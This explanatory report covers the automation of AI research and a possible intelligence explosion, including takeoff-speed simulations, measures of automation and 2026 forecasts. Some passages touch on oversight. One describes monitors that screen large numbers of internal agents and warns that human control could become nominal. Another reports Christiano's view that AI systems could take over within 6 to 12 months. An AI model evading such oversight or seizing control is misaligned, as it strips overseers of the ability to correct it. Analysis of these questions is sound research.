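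The estimate for ability is the less reliable of the two. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, the length of task that models complete half the time, to infer how quickly the human share shrinks. He assumes that tasks become rarer with length at a regular rate, so each doubling of the time horizon removes the same fraction of the tasks that remain. But a short task can still be hard to automate. A meeting in which senior researchers cancel a project might last an hour, and a model with a time horizon of a month might still make the wrong decision. If the last human tasks are hard because they need judgement, longer time horizons could overstate how fast those tasks are disappearing.

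### Whether full automation would be a break

Some accounts treat full automation as the threshold that matters, because even at 99 per cent automation the supply of human researchers still limits the pace of research. Once AI systems can do every task, each gain in efficiency enlarges the entire research workforce. Chan and colleagues calculate that, even at the current pace of efficiency improvements, this workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow as much.

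Others expect a smooth rise, in which AI systems learn to do one task after another and people concentrate on the tasks that are left. Forethought starts its analysis at full automation but expects progress to speed up considerably before then. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen even though AI never takes over the last task.

The Amdahl table shows that both positions can be right, depending on how good AI is at everything else when it learns the last task. If AI works ten times as fast as people, going from 99 to 100 per cent of research tasks raises the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 10, with no noticeable break. If it works 1,000 times as fast, the same step raises the speed-up from 91 to 1,000. A sudden jump therefore requires AI systems to be far ahead of people at most research tasks while still unable to do a few.

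Current systems look uneven in this way. Claude already far surpasses skilled people at speeding up small training programs, but it is still weak at choosing goals. If this pattern lasts, the final steps of automation will have a larger effect than the early ones, and earlier progress will be a poor guide to what follows. The jump would still be smaller than the table implies, because once a company removes its last human bottleneck, chips will probably become the next one.

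Full automation is thus a reasonable threshold for asking whether research could keep accelerating without people. It is less useful for predicting when the pace will change, because the pace could rise several-fold before full automation and might not jump when it is reached. The cost condition deserves as much attention, since a system that can do everything but only at great expense changes little until it becomes cheaper.

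### How to tell that AI has passed a threshold

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and of the consequences. Most of the thresholds above have a measure that fits, although the measures were not designed as tests for them.

For the research intern and the automated coder, the obvious evidence is performance on sample research tasks. This is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because real projects have vaguer goals, take longer and involve more coordination, and models may have seen some of the test problems during training. Scores can therefore show that AI systems are getting closer to automating the work, but not how far they still have to go. A company could also use software to record how its researchers spend their time. If they stop writing code and don't spend the saved time checking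 the AI's code, the company has something like an automated coder.

To find out whether AI matches human researchers, a company could give the same tasks to people working alone, AI systems working alone and mixed teams. If mixed teams do better than AI alone, people are still contributing something. To test whether human oversight improves the result, the company would need mixed teams in which the person mainly reviews the AI's work, not ones that simply divide the tasks. It would also need to report how skilled the human participants were, because an AI that beats a median engineer may not beat the best. To test the equal-cost threshold, it would have to give every group the same budget. Such trials are expensive and human results vary between them, so it would be hard to track small changes over time.

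To judge whether AI has reached Clark's threshold, we need evidence about who makes the decisions. The paper proposes listing the actions that AI systems may take without human approval, and asking staff after each major decision, such as the launch of a training run, how much AI contributed to it. A fall in the number of researchers would be another sign. None of these is conclusive, because a company may forbid its AI systems to do things they could do well, allow them to do things they do badly, or keep researchers it no longer needs.

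It is also hard to tell when an AI system is working alone. AL5, the highest level in Anthropic's automation index, requires an AI system to identify a problem, decide what work to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases went to people. Staff also supervise the agents they work with. But with so many agents, people could remain formally in charge while having little influence on most of the work. A strict test of autonomy would then not be met, even though AI systems were already working largely on their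 own.

Algorithmic efficiency is the natural measure for Anthropic's doubling test. If efficiency normally triples each year, a doubled pace means a ninefold gain in a year, or threefold in six months. A company that measures its own models consistently could probably detect that. Outsiders would find it difficult, because estimates of today's pace already range from about threefold to tenfold a year, and a rise from threefold to ninefold would fall within that range. The company would also have to show that AI caused the change, rather than a larger supply of chips for experiments.

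Efficiency progress also affects whether an explosion occurs. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing its rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about that outcome, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Better data on this rate would therefore be more useful than a precise score for how closely AI resembles a human researcher.

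The share of research spending that goes on compute is easier to report but less informative. If a company spends twice as much on chips as on staff, compute's share is 67 per cent. If investors then pay for three times as many chips at the same price and the staff stays the same, the share rises to 86 per cent, even if AI has taken over no tasks. The share would be more informative alongside a breakdown of how much compute goes to running AI researchers and how much to experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute, along with its automation index and its measures of oversight.

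Companies have not said what they would do if measures of research automation reached a particular level. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the proposed measures as lagging proxies and notes that they come with no threshold for too much automation. It adds that Anthropic has published several such figures without proposing a level at which they would trigger limits. If a company reported that 26 per cent of its research was AI-led in one month and 60 per cent a year later, it would have documented a large change, but neither the company nor a regulator would have agreed beforehand whether 60 per cent was a reason to stop.

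## How fast progress could become after full automation

"Takeoff speed" means how quickly AI would go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them, but it has no standard measure. Some authors start counting when AI can do all of a company's coding, others start when it can do all AI research, and a few look at the growth of the world economy instead. Two forecasts of a one-year takeoff can therefore describe different events.

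### The older debate

Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought AI progress could become very fast. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that modest changes to the design of a mind can have enormous effects. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have a similar design, yet only humans build cities. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described the speed of progress as the effort that goes into improving a system divided by how hard the system is to improve. Once the system supplies most of that effort, each gain in ability adds to the effort, and progress speeds up unless the difficulty rises as fast. Bostrom was uncertain how long this would take but found days or weeks plausible, according to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

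The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, doubted that a few insights into design could matter so much. He thought most progress comes from many small improvements, which firms across the economy make, sell and copy. He argued that a self-improving system would need to get most of these from outside, so no single project could get far ahead of the others. He did think machines might one day make growth much faster, but across the whole economy rather than within one project.

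The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at AI research, someone will build one that is fairly good at it, and companies will use it. Progress would then speed up in stages, and by the time the excellent one arrived, weaker systems would already have made many of the easy improvements. Christiano still expected fast growth, with the world economy doubling within four years before it ever doubled within one. Doubling currently takes more than twenty years.

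Events so far fit Christiano's premise, since companies have used each model in research as soon as it was useful. But progress that starts gradually could still speed up sharply later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that the two sides may disagree less than they appear to. It cites a 2023 model by Tom Davidson in which even modest automation speeds up research considerably, so the world has often changed a great deal by the time AI fully matches people. It also describes a third position, that fundamental constraints will limit the pace whatever role AI plays in research.

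### A simulation of the software loop

In their Forethought paper, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to quantify the rise with a simulation that starts on the day a company fully automates its AI research. For each human researcher, the company can run 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, so it has 900 times as much labour. The simulation assumes that the company's stock of chips never grows.

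The simulation's first input is the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software improves after full automation. Davidson and Houlden cite a survey in which five AI researchers guessed that overall AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of all progress, it would have to improve 10 times as fast to produce that fivefold speed-up. A simple economic formula gives a 15-fold speed-up in software. In that formula, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up discovery only 2.8-fold, because they duplicate work and share the same chips, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because, as Christiano argues, weaker systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

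By their estimate, software had recently been doubling every three months, where a doubling means any improvement as useful as having twice as many AI researchers. With an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes about 11 days. The length of each later one follows from the formula

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)).

Here *r* is the returns to research effort, already reduced to account for the fixed stock of chips, and *p* measures how much adding researchers in parallel speeds up discovery. With the median *p* of 0.3, twice as many researchers make discovery about 23 per cent faster. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes 11 days. With the median *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the one before.

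The simulation also requires an estimate of how far software can improve, because *r* falls by the same amount after every doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first system able to automate AI research takes about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses in a lifetime of learning. They then guess that, after matching a person's efficiency, learning could become another 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times as efficient, partly because the brain gets very little data for its size and much of what an AI researcher learns in life has nothing to do with AI.

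When they also allow for uncertainty in the first figure, they put the total at 6 to 16 factors of ten, which they equate with 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace. They acknowledge that this is the weakest input. On the GPT-2 measure, algorithms improved 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is less than three factors of ten.

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. In about 60 per cent of runs, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in about 20 per cent, at least ten years did. Within four months, at least three years of progress happened in about 40 per cent of runs and at least ten years in about 10 per cent. A year of progress here means the recent yearly progress from software and chips combined, so three years of progress without new chips requires six years of software progress at the usual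 rate.

### Which inputs matter most

The table shows the formula's results for three values of *r*, with the other inputs at their medians. These are new calculations, in which the median distance of 11 years equals 88 doublings of software.

| Returns (*r*) at the start | Second doubling, compared with the first | Highest pace, compared with the start | AI progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
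| 0.5 | 23% longer | no increase | about 1.2 years |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 1.3 times | about 4 years |
| 2.4 | 11% shorter | about 55 times | about 10 years |

In the median case, the feedback adds little. Progress is fastest when software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits, and nearly all of the four years come from the initial jump. With an *r* of 2.4, feedback becomes the main source of progress, and software comes close to its limits within the year.

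The initial speed-up matters less for the most extreme outcomes. Raising it from 2 to 32 while *r* stays at 1.2 increases the first year's progress from about 1.1 to 6.5 years. Increasing the distance to the limits from 6 to 16 years raises the first year's progress only from about 3.3 to 5.1 years at that *r*, but from under 6 to nearly 15 years at an *r* of 2.4. Ten years of progress in one year therefore usually takes both a high *r* and distant limits.

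The median *r* of 1.2 depends on the assumption that labour and compute contribute equally to research effort. If labour has a weight of one-third, as in the earlier calculations, the same model gives an *r* of 0.8, and progress slows after the initial jump. Ho and Whitfill's estimates for a fixed stock of chips, 0.4 to 0.6, are lower still. A company in the top row of the table would have 900 times as much research labour but make hardly more progress than in an ordinary year. Any new chips would add to that progress.

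Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI takes over research gradually, and the share of runs with ten years of progress in one year rose to 32 per cent. But they also raised both *r* and the distance to the limits, so the increase doesn't show that a gradual start makes the explosion bigger. Adding retraining time barely changed the results, because they assumed that companies shorten their training runs in step with progress.

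### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues get a more dramatic result from a simpler calculation. They assume that AI systems do all the research, that *r* stays at the level Ho and Whitfill estimated, and that neither compute nor data holds progress back. On these assumptions, AI progress would be ten times as fast as it is now after roughly a year and a half.

In Chan and colleagues' model, the growth rate of software quality *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). With the average estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, the exponent is 0.39. Each doubling of quality therefore raises the growth rate by 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. The growth rate rises tenfold after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings, which they round up to nine. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as recent estimates of training efficiency suggest, all nine take 4.5 ×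 (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

Most of the acceleration comes near the end. The nine doublings take 17 months, compared with about 40 at today's pace, so software progress over the whole period averages only about 2.4 times its usual rate. The calculation may underestimate the pace, because it starts at today's rate and leaves out the jump that Davidson and Houlden expect when a company suddenly has far more researchers.

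The result is optimistic in other respects. The speed depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio, and a λ of 1.40 is implausibly high. If λ were 0.6, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, and β were low enough to leave *r* unchanged, a tenfold increase would take about three years. If labour had a weight of only one-half in research effort and the stock of chips were fixed, the exponent would be negative and progress would slow from the start. The result shows only how strong the feedback could be without bottlenecks.

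### Why the acceleration would end

Taken literally, the formula also implies that infinitely many more doublings would happen in the two months after the ninth doubling. Ord expects that this won't happen, because there would be a minimum time between generations of AI.

He thinks it more plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Capability grows exponentially while people do the research. As AI systems take over, research approaches machine speed, so the time between generations shrinks and the growth rate climbs. Once that time can't shrink any further, the growth rate holds steady at a much higher level, until capability levels off near some limit. If every generation doubles capability and the time between generations falls from six months to a minimum of one month, growth rises from fourfold a year to about 4,000-fold a year.

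That limit may lie well below the greatest possible intelligence. Ord mentions that the limits of neural networks, silicon chips, or the available training data could each end the rise early. He also shows that measurements over a short period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the returns may weaken or strengthen later. He adds that even without acceleration, a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's worth of human progress every year and many of the same dangers.

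Tadepalli also shows that progress can pass the threshold for an explosion and still speed up very slowly. In his central case, the return for cost, the smaller of the two returns, is 1.07. Each 1 per cent increase in cumulative research, adjusted for duplicated work, eventually raises the growth rate by 0.07 per cent, so doubling it makes progress only about 5 per cent faster.

His 49 per cent is therefore the chance that progress keeps accelerating with chips and human labour held fixed, even if too slowly to bring a lot of progress within a year. Davidson and Houlden's 60 per cent is the chance of getting that much progress within a year, which the initial jump can deliver even if the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration.

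### The *AI 2027* forecast and its successor

The scenario *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes a takeoff that lasts less than a year. The forecast behind it, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), estimates how long people would need for each step towards superintelligence without help from AI or more training compute. It then simulates how much AI would shorten each step. The dates in the table are its median estimates, assuming a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

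| Milestone | Median date | Speed-up of software progress | Human time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Superintelligence at every cognitive task | April 2028 | 2,000 times | – |

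The 19 years of human work between a superhuman and a superintelligent researcher shrink to about four months because the speed-up rises from 25-fold to 250-fold. These estimates are very uncertain, with an 80 per cent interval for human time on the last step that runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The interval for the final date runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note in December 2025 saying that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

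Davidson and Houlden give about a 20 per cent chance of a takeoff faster than this median. They start with AI systems only as able as the company's staff and assume at most a 32-fold speed-up at that point. Kokotajlo and Lifland give much more weight to ability. They expect a system with far better judgement than the best human researcher to choose better experiments and so learn more from the same chips. Even so, a 2,000-fold speed-up on a fixed stock of chips is a lot to expect. In the standard formula with equal weights on labour and compute, it is possible only if the elasticity of substitution between them is above about 0.92.

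The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), which replaced this forecast, gives research taste the central role. Once AI does all the coding, faster coding helps less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of capability can take less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. If it doesn't, the explosion may stall until the company gets more compute. The simulations produce both outcomes, and in some of them superintelligence follows a superhuman AI researcher within months.

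With Eli Lifland's inputs, the new model gives a 26 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of AI being able to do all the coding, and a 43 per cent chance that it arrives within three. The older forecast's median for a similar interval was about one year, so such a fast takeoff looks less likely under the new model. Taste is probably the right ability for the model to focus on, but researchers have hardly begun to measure it. Anthropic's tests, for example, covered a few hundred decisions that the company had selected based on how they turned out.

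### Acceleration confined to checkable work

A software explosion would not necessarily make AI better at everything, because only the narrow capabilities that help find better algorithms feed back into AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues work out when the broad capabilities that matter to the wider economy would fall behind.

Suppose the feedback has a strength of 1.2, where anything above 1 means that algorithmic progress accelerates. Suppose also that each 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency makes broad capabilities 0.3 per cent less responsive to the next gain, perhaps because there is too little data about the relevant work. The corresponding figure for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. This is below 1, so their growth slows down while the growth of algorithmic efficiency speeds up.

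Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration would plausibly cover work that is easy to check, including algorithm optimisation and much of mathematics and coding. Ord points out that much recent progress came from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify. Where no program can rate the result, performance might level off even with unlimited compute.

A narrow acceleration could look general on some charts. METR's time horizon could in principle rise to infinity, but according to Ord this would only mean that AI had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks tested. It might still be poor at learning from few examples or at original work.

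AI research includes both kinds of work, so a narrow acceleration might stall before AI could do all of it. Tests can show whether code runs, but it is much harder to judge whether a study has advanced the field. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a 30 per cent chance that the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher would require a scientific breakthrough, such as a method that learns from far less data or without clear right answers. They guessed that people would need about five years to make it, which would shrink to one year if research went five times as fast. If people would need 20 years, the breakthrough would still take four at that speed, and superhuman coders would spend those years working for human researchers who still had to make the decisions.

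Chan and colleagues note that society would have more time to respond if AI became superhuman in fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it became superhuman in general. Superhuman hacking could still do harm in the meantime.

### What revenue and hardware add

Software improvements will eventually run out, and progress will then depend more on the number of chips. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and compute have each contributed about half of recent progress. If software reached its limits while compute kept growing at its current rate, AI would improve at about half of today's pace. To match today's pace with compute alone, companies would have to increase training compute about 20-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. Unless companies added chips much faster, progress would slow down after a software explosion, although AI would by then be far more capable.

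A company could spend revenue on training compute and data, which would make the next model better even without better algorithms. It could also buy chips to run experiments and AI researchers, who would then find better algorithms. In Cunningham and colleagues' condition, the strengths of these two channels and the software loop must add up to more than 1.

For example, suppose a 1 per cent gain in capability raises revenue by 0.8 per cent. If 1 per cent more training compute and 1 per cent more data together raise capability by 0.4 per cent, the channel through training has a strength of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Adding 0.5 for the software loop and 0.2 for the channel through research chips brings the total to 1.02, just enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

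Individual companies already use their growing income to buy more chips, but this revenue loop may work less well for the whole industry. One company can buy more chips without much effect on the price, but if all of them do, the price will rise unless factories can produce more.

AI can also help design better chips for existing factories to make, but a new design improves only the chips made after it. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If every new chip were suddenly twice as good, total computing power after a year would be about 70 per cent higher than without the improvement.

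New manufacturing methods could bring larger gains but take much longer. Ord, for example, expects it to take decades to develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips. AI systems could shorten the design work, but someone would still have to build and test the machines and find suppliers for the special materials. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could also speed up robotics and so automate chip production. The factories would then need fewer workers, but they would need a supply of robots.

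Lifland's adjustments to the AI Futures Model give a sense of how long these loops take. The model leaves out automated hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. Largely for that reason, he raised his probability of a takeoff in under three years from 43 to 60 per cent, but his probability of one in under a year only from 26 to 30 per cent.

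## Forecasts of when AI matches top human researchers

AI could match the best human researchers without AI progress speeding up much, because a shortage of chips or slow training runs might still limit progress. Most published forecasts are about when AI will reach that ability, and few people have estimated how much progress might then accelerate. The forecast dates changed a good deal during 2026, and in November one group moved its own at least a year earlier.

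### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months. It now defines an automated coder as AI that a leading company would keep using for software engineering even if the alternative were to keep all its software engineers. This is a lower threshold than automating all coding, because engineers could still be worth employing alongside such a system. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

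Those dates relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to replace a company's engineers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two other methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to a level they guess would accompany an automated coder. That revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The other, their preferred method, extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. It assumes that the gain over working without AI (uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady rate.

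Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives around May 2028. The date depends heavily on the inputs. With an uplift of 4, as in Anthropic's staff survey, and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the automated coder is only nine months away. With an uplift of 1.04, the lowest figure from METR's late-2025 trial, and Kokotajlo's doubling time, it is nearly four years away.

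All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge they may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Halstead thought the model's forecasts were overconfident, so he lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent, and by January 2035 from nearly 90 to 80 per cent. The AI Futures Project also said its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would not prove them wrong.

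### The revisions of November 2026

In November, METR published an investigation of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, based on unusually deep access to the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the speed of progress by about 1.7, which would be five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

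All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They count this milestone as reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They published in a hurry and warn of possible modelling errors, but think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

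A 1.7-fold pace is a 70 per cent gain, far above the 25 to 36 per cent that the cube-root rule implies for a fourfold uplift. To reach that pace under the rule, each researcher would have to produce 10 to 19 times as much as without AI. Uplift may have risen steeply since Anthropic's survey in March, the rule may understate what AI contributes, or METR's central estimate may be too high. At the bottom of METR's range, progress is 30 per cent faster and AI's share of the gain is about 23 per cent, which roughly fits the survey. METR's range therefore runs from a modest effect to a very large one.

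Outsiders can't easily narrow down the timing. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Results from the public models alone could equally reflect a single jump with Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. In METR's favour, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In September, the company had found that its pace had not yet doubled.

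Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier, though not all by as much. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50 per cent. He also reports that Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay argued that progress would speed up in stages, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

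Ramez Naam draws the opposite conclusion from data on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he finds that the length of research tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time inside the company grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark, and so miss how messy ordinary work is. He makes little use of data from Anthropic, which has released less detail, so his finding doesn't directly contradict METR's. Capability scores could be rising twice as fast while messy projects remain hard, if the acceleration is confined to checkable work.

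### Dates from companies, trends and panels

In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but gives no probability of meeting that target. Clark and OpenAI know about unreleased models, but they have a commercial interest in seeming close to the goal.

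Chan and colleagues report that tentative extrapolations suggest AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The extrapolations use METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months at first and about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues don't give a starting point. If the horizon was 16 hours in April 2026, doubling every three months would raise it to about 8,200 hours by July 2028, or four years of full-time work. Doubling every four months would raise it to about ten months of work, and doubling every seven months to about six weeks.

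The forecast is conservative if the recent trend continues, and it holds even if progress slows moderately. But a model with a horizon of several months would still fail half of all projects of that length, so calling such work "automated" would overstate what the model can do.

Forecasts for AI in general tend to be later. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a large panel of experts and superforecasters since June 2025. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that, assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The definition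 of AGI is demanding, since AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

In July 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, were earlier: August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that estimates for such thresholds had fallen from about 50 years away to about five, even where the test includes robotics.

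| Source and date | What AI must be able to do | Forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Be worth more to a company than all its software engineers | Median mid-2028 | Model and judgement |
| Clark, May 2026 | Build its own successor | About 60% by end of 2028 | Judgement |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | Outperform strong professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | Expert median 2050 | Survey, assuming arrival before 2100 |
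| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass a set of tests for general AI | Median October 2032 | Public forecasts |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Carry out larger research projects unaided | March 2028 | Company target |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Complete months-long research projects | Mid-2028 | Extrapolated time horizons |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Be worth more than the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | Model and METR's estimate, assuming no deliberate slowdown |

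Definitions explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2050, because AI could replace AI researchers well before it outperformed every lawyer and accountant. Small changes of wording can matter just as much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for full automation of labour was 2116. The forecasters also disagree about what will happen, since someone who expects automated research in 2027 and a fast takeoff afterwards can't also expect AGI in 2050.

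### Forecasts of acceleration

In a pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked ten superforecasters and eight experts directly about acceleration. The experts had experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) reports their estimates of the probability that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

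This threshold would be hard to reach. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. Tripling that pace would fit three years of growth into one, an increase of about 2,500-fold a year. Unless training compute also grew faster than usual, algorithms would have to improve about 550-fold a year for two years.

The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to grow much faster and post-training was the area most likely to accelerate.

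The survey then asked them to suppose that AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5 per cent. METR concludes that this result would resolve most of the groups' disagreement. Even then, both groups would consider a threefold acceleration unlikely. One reason may be time, since a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin before 2027. If progress ran at twice the old pace in 2027, it would have to run at four times the old pace in 2028 to average three times over the two years.

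If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the survey thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical. The two groups disagreed even more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent.

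With only eight experts, the median lies halfway between the fourth and fifth answers, so one changed answer could move it noticeably. METR calls some of the aggregates fragile because individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The survey also predates METR's work at Anthropic. A doubling at one company is less than a tripling sustained for two years, but METR measured the doubling against 2024 and 2025, when progress was already faster than in the survey's reference period. The survey's figures of 8 and 20 per cent might well be higher today.

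### Interviews with AI researchers

Interviews help explain such disagreements. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They found seven through publications on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere.

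Seventeen described a similar path from coding to research. AI first helps people program faster, then takes over parts of the research under human direction, and finally carries out whole research cycles alone. Their predictions diverged after that point. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder. Two of them thought the hard part was recognising a good idea, since AI can easily produce many.

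Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path through incremental improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. People at the companies have watched AI improve at first hand, but both groups also have reasons for their views besides the evidence. The companies attract believers and need to impress investors. Academics remember decades of broken promises about AI, and one participant said that anyone who raised the subject in academia risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

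Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share among AI researchers could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 93 per cent, and this sample was not random. Field and colleagues looked for people who had worked on the subject, and 157 of the 182 they invited did not take part. If all 157 disagreed, the share among those invited would be 11 per cent, and if all agreed, it would be 97 per cent. The interviews are good evidence of which arguments researchers find persuasive, but they are no evidence of how many expect an intelligence explosion.

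### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasts of automated research have erred in both directions. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline of *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By August, they estimated 70 to 90 per cent.

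In that August assessment, actual progress was especially far behind the scenario on how much AI speeds up software research. Three months later, the group judged AI's contribution to the pace of progress to be five months ahead of the scenario. Much of the change came from METR's new estimate of something nobody had measured well before, though AI may also have improved quickly in those months.

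Other forecasts besides *AI 2027* also had to be revised. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that its author began that year with a probability of about 25 per cent that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. After GPT-5 came out, he considered full automation within three years about half as likely as he had before. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported a revision in the other direction, with its author now expecting faster progress than in 2025.

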